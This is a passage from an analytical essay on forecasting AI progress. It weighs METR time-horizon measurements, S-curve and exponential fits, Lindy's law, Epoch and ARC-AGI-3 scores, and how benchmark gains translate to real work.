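These measurements were near the limit of METR's task set, and METR warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable because it had so few tasks of that length. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that errors in the human task times probably inflate the horizons of the best models. One method suggests a reduction of about 30 per cent, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. A 30 per cent cut would leave Opus 4.6 at more than eight hours, and a 60 per cent cut would leave it at about five, close to the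 predicted ceiling.

In November 2026, METR extended its measurements using some tasks far longer than any in the earlier set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, more than six times even the adjusted ceiling. These figures are second-hand, but they would have to be badly wrong for the single S-curve to fit.

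The two-part model has done better, since it allowed growth to continue into the summer. But it implied that growth would be flattening by November, and a doubling time of 3.6 months is no slower than before. Ge and colleagues had said that growth would continue if there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning. That condition is sensible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because whenever a predicted plateau fails to appear, a supporter can attribute that to a breakthrough.

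### Whether every doubling is the same size

A chart might also flatten because of the tasks rather than the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in October. METR's method assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data. They inferred each task's difficulty from which models had completed it, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

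Tasks got steadily harder with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The alternative version predicted the models' results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

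They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into human time, the points fell almost exactly on METR's chart after rescaling, so the flat stretch did not create the trend. But they warn that tasks longer than the current ones could have flat or steep stretches of their own. Even if the models keep improving at the same rate, horizons could level off if week-long tasks turn out to be unusually hard for AI, or shoot up if they turn out to be unusually easy.

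### Why early data fit both curves

The two curves are hard to tell apart for a simple mathematical reason. An S-curve with ceiling L and growth rate r, whose turning point is at time t₀, has this formula:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before the turning point, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(r(t − t₀)). The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling it is 1 per cent lower, at 10 per cent it is 10 per cent lower, and at the turning point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50 per cent lower.

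If horizons double every four months and have reached a tenth of their ceiling, the turning point is only about 13 months away, but the S-curve is still just 10 per cent below the exponential. METR's margins of error are much wider than that, so the data would show no sign of a slowdown a year before the turning point. This is also why METR rejects the S-curve as a forecasting tool. Fitting one to early data means estimating the ceiling from tiny shortfalls below the exponential, so small changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

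Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used more flexible methods and found the same problem. He fitted four shapes to METR's data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of growth that could speed up, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. AI reaches a one-month horizon around September 2028 with steady exponential growth and in November 2027 with the fastest-growing shape. It almost never gets there with the shape that levels off. Moss concludes that the choice among the shapes depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

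Being unable to tell which curve is right matters for forecasts several years ahead, but much less for the next few months, when all the curves that fit the past give nearly the same forecast. Ge and colleagues' single S-curve was unusual in placing the turning point in the past, so new data could contradict it within weeks.

A forecast of a slowdown is more useful if it names a cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computation, but that once it took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as their total spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent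 to tenfold growth a year. The prediction still has a year to run, and people can check the proposed cause separately by looking at how developers divide their computation.

### A rule for trends nobody understands

Alexander agrees that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For forecasters who lack that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of expecting a process to continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote, and calculates a 22 per cent chance that the trend will end within two years.

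The calculation assumes that the forecaster has no idea how far through its life the trend is, so that every fraction between zero and one is equally likely. A trend that has lasted t years will last at least s more if the fraction already completed is less than t/(t + s). The chance that it ends within s years is therefore:

1 − t/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the formula gives 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent. The trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years. Alexander calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The average is infinite under this formula, because a few trends would last extraordinarily long.

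The answer depends heavily on when the trend began, as the table shows.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 3% | 7% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% | 26% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| Faster growth since 2024 | 2 | 50% | 71% |

Alexander admits that people choose 2019 somewhat arbitrarily. His wording seems to support a later date, since he says the forecaster should count from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's horizons began growing faster around 2024, which would make the present trend two years old and the chance of another change by 2028 about 50 per cent. That change could be a further acceleration, so the chance of a plateau would be below 50 per cent even if the forecaster counts from 2024.

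The rule also measures a trend's age in years, but a technology might reach its limits after a certain amount of research rather than a certain time. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the effort going into AI research has roughly tripled each year. If that continues, the total in two years will be nine times the total so far, and the same rule gives an 89 per cent chance that the trend ends by then. The past is evidence against this version of the rule. If effort had tripled every year since 2019, a trend that was one year old in 2020 would have had only a 1 in 729 chance of lasting until 2026, compared with 1 in 7 if we count in years. But the rule itself gives no reason to prefer either unit.

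Airspeed shows how the rule can fail. By 1976 aircraft had been getting faster for 73 years, so the rule would have given a chance of under 3 per cent that the record would stop rising within two years. The record stopped rising that year. One failure doesn't refute a rule that allows for a 3 per cent chance, especially when we picked the case because the record stopped. But it does show why Alexander recommends the rule only to people who know nothing about what drives the trend. AI forecasters know a good deal about spending, chips and data, so a claim that the trend is about to end because money will run out should be judged on the funding figures.

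The rule is most useful against a forecaster who predicts that a trend will end but gives no cause. That forecaster has no grounds for saying that a seven-year-old trend will end this year. Even with the least favourable starting date in the table, the rule gives the trend an even chance of lasting two more years.

### Whether AI's record has been smooth

Extending a trend is safer if progress has been steady, and on the Epoch Capabilities Index it mostly has been. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, and the gain from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. The main exception came in the spring of 2024, when the index began rising nearly twice as fast as before.

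Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. The test is a set of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026 and reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent at the time. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

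A discontinuity requires a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so a new test scored in percentages can't show one, even when scores rise from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in under six months. Before March there was no earlier rate to measure. From March to July, scores improved by about 7.4 points a month, and Astra's score was about three months ahead of that trend. Even a perfect score of 100 would have been less than a year ahead.

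Percentages also distort the shape of progress. Even if a model improves steadily, its scores on almost any test will follow an S-curve, staying near zero for a long time, then rising quickly, then flattening near the top. One way to correct for this is to convert each score into odds, the ratio of success to failure. If scores on ARC-AGI-3 are treated as success rates, the odds rose from about 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, roughly tripling each month in both periods. The apparent leap could therefore be steady, very fast progress, though three points can't establish a trend.

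Choosing either points or odds is hard to defend, because AI capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a small step in a score could correspond to a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. On this view, people who say AI is improving exponentially and people who say it has stalled are both claiming more than their charts can support. Time horizons at least have a unit people understand, though Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that the steps aren't equal there either.

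The way a test is run can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. That difference of 37.2 percentage points is larger than the improvement from July to September.

Epoch's index is smoother partly because it combines many tests, so a leap on one moves it only a little. It also relies mainly on publicly available models. METR got a different result when Anthropic gave it access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the increase to research feedback.

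The finding is less secure than the margin suggests. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who attribute the gains to spending on computation, although METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos with no other change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

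If METR is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. By the survey's definition, that is one year ahead of trend, far short of a discontinuity. Still, anyone who had extended the old trend line would have seriously underestimated progress, whereas the S-curve argument is that extending a trend leads to overestimates.

### Which height matters

Even if a trend line is perfectly reliable, it is hard to know what AI will be able to do when the line reaches a given height. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, but it gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Researchers can forecast perplexity quite well, but nobody could have worked out what level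 of it would produce a good chess player without training the model. The page argues that, in the same way, nobody knows what level on any chart corresponds to an AI that could kill everyone.

Time horizons partly answer this objection, because an hour of human work is a meaningful unit outside the test. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026 and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month in the spring of 2027 and a working year around the middle of 2028. But METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, and METR compares the models with people who are new to the project. A model that could do a year of such work might still be unable to do a year of an experienced employee's job.

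In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. His comparison suggests that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the chart implies. The length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Some gap is to be expected because the companies and METR select tasks differently, but a widening gap means that the two trends are also growing at different rates.

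METR's November update tested models on some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI ability, a normal part of its own researchers' job, and its staff found none of the results useful.
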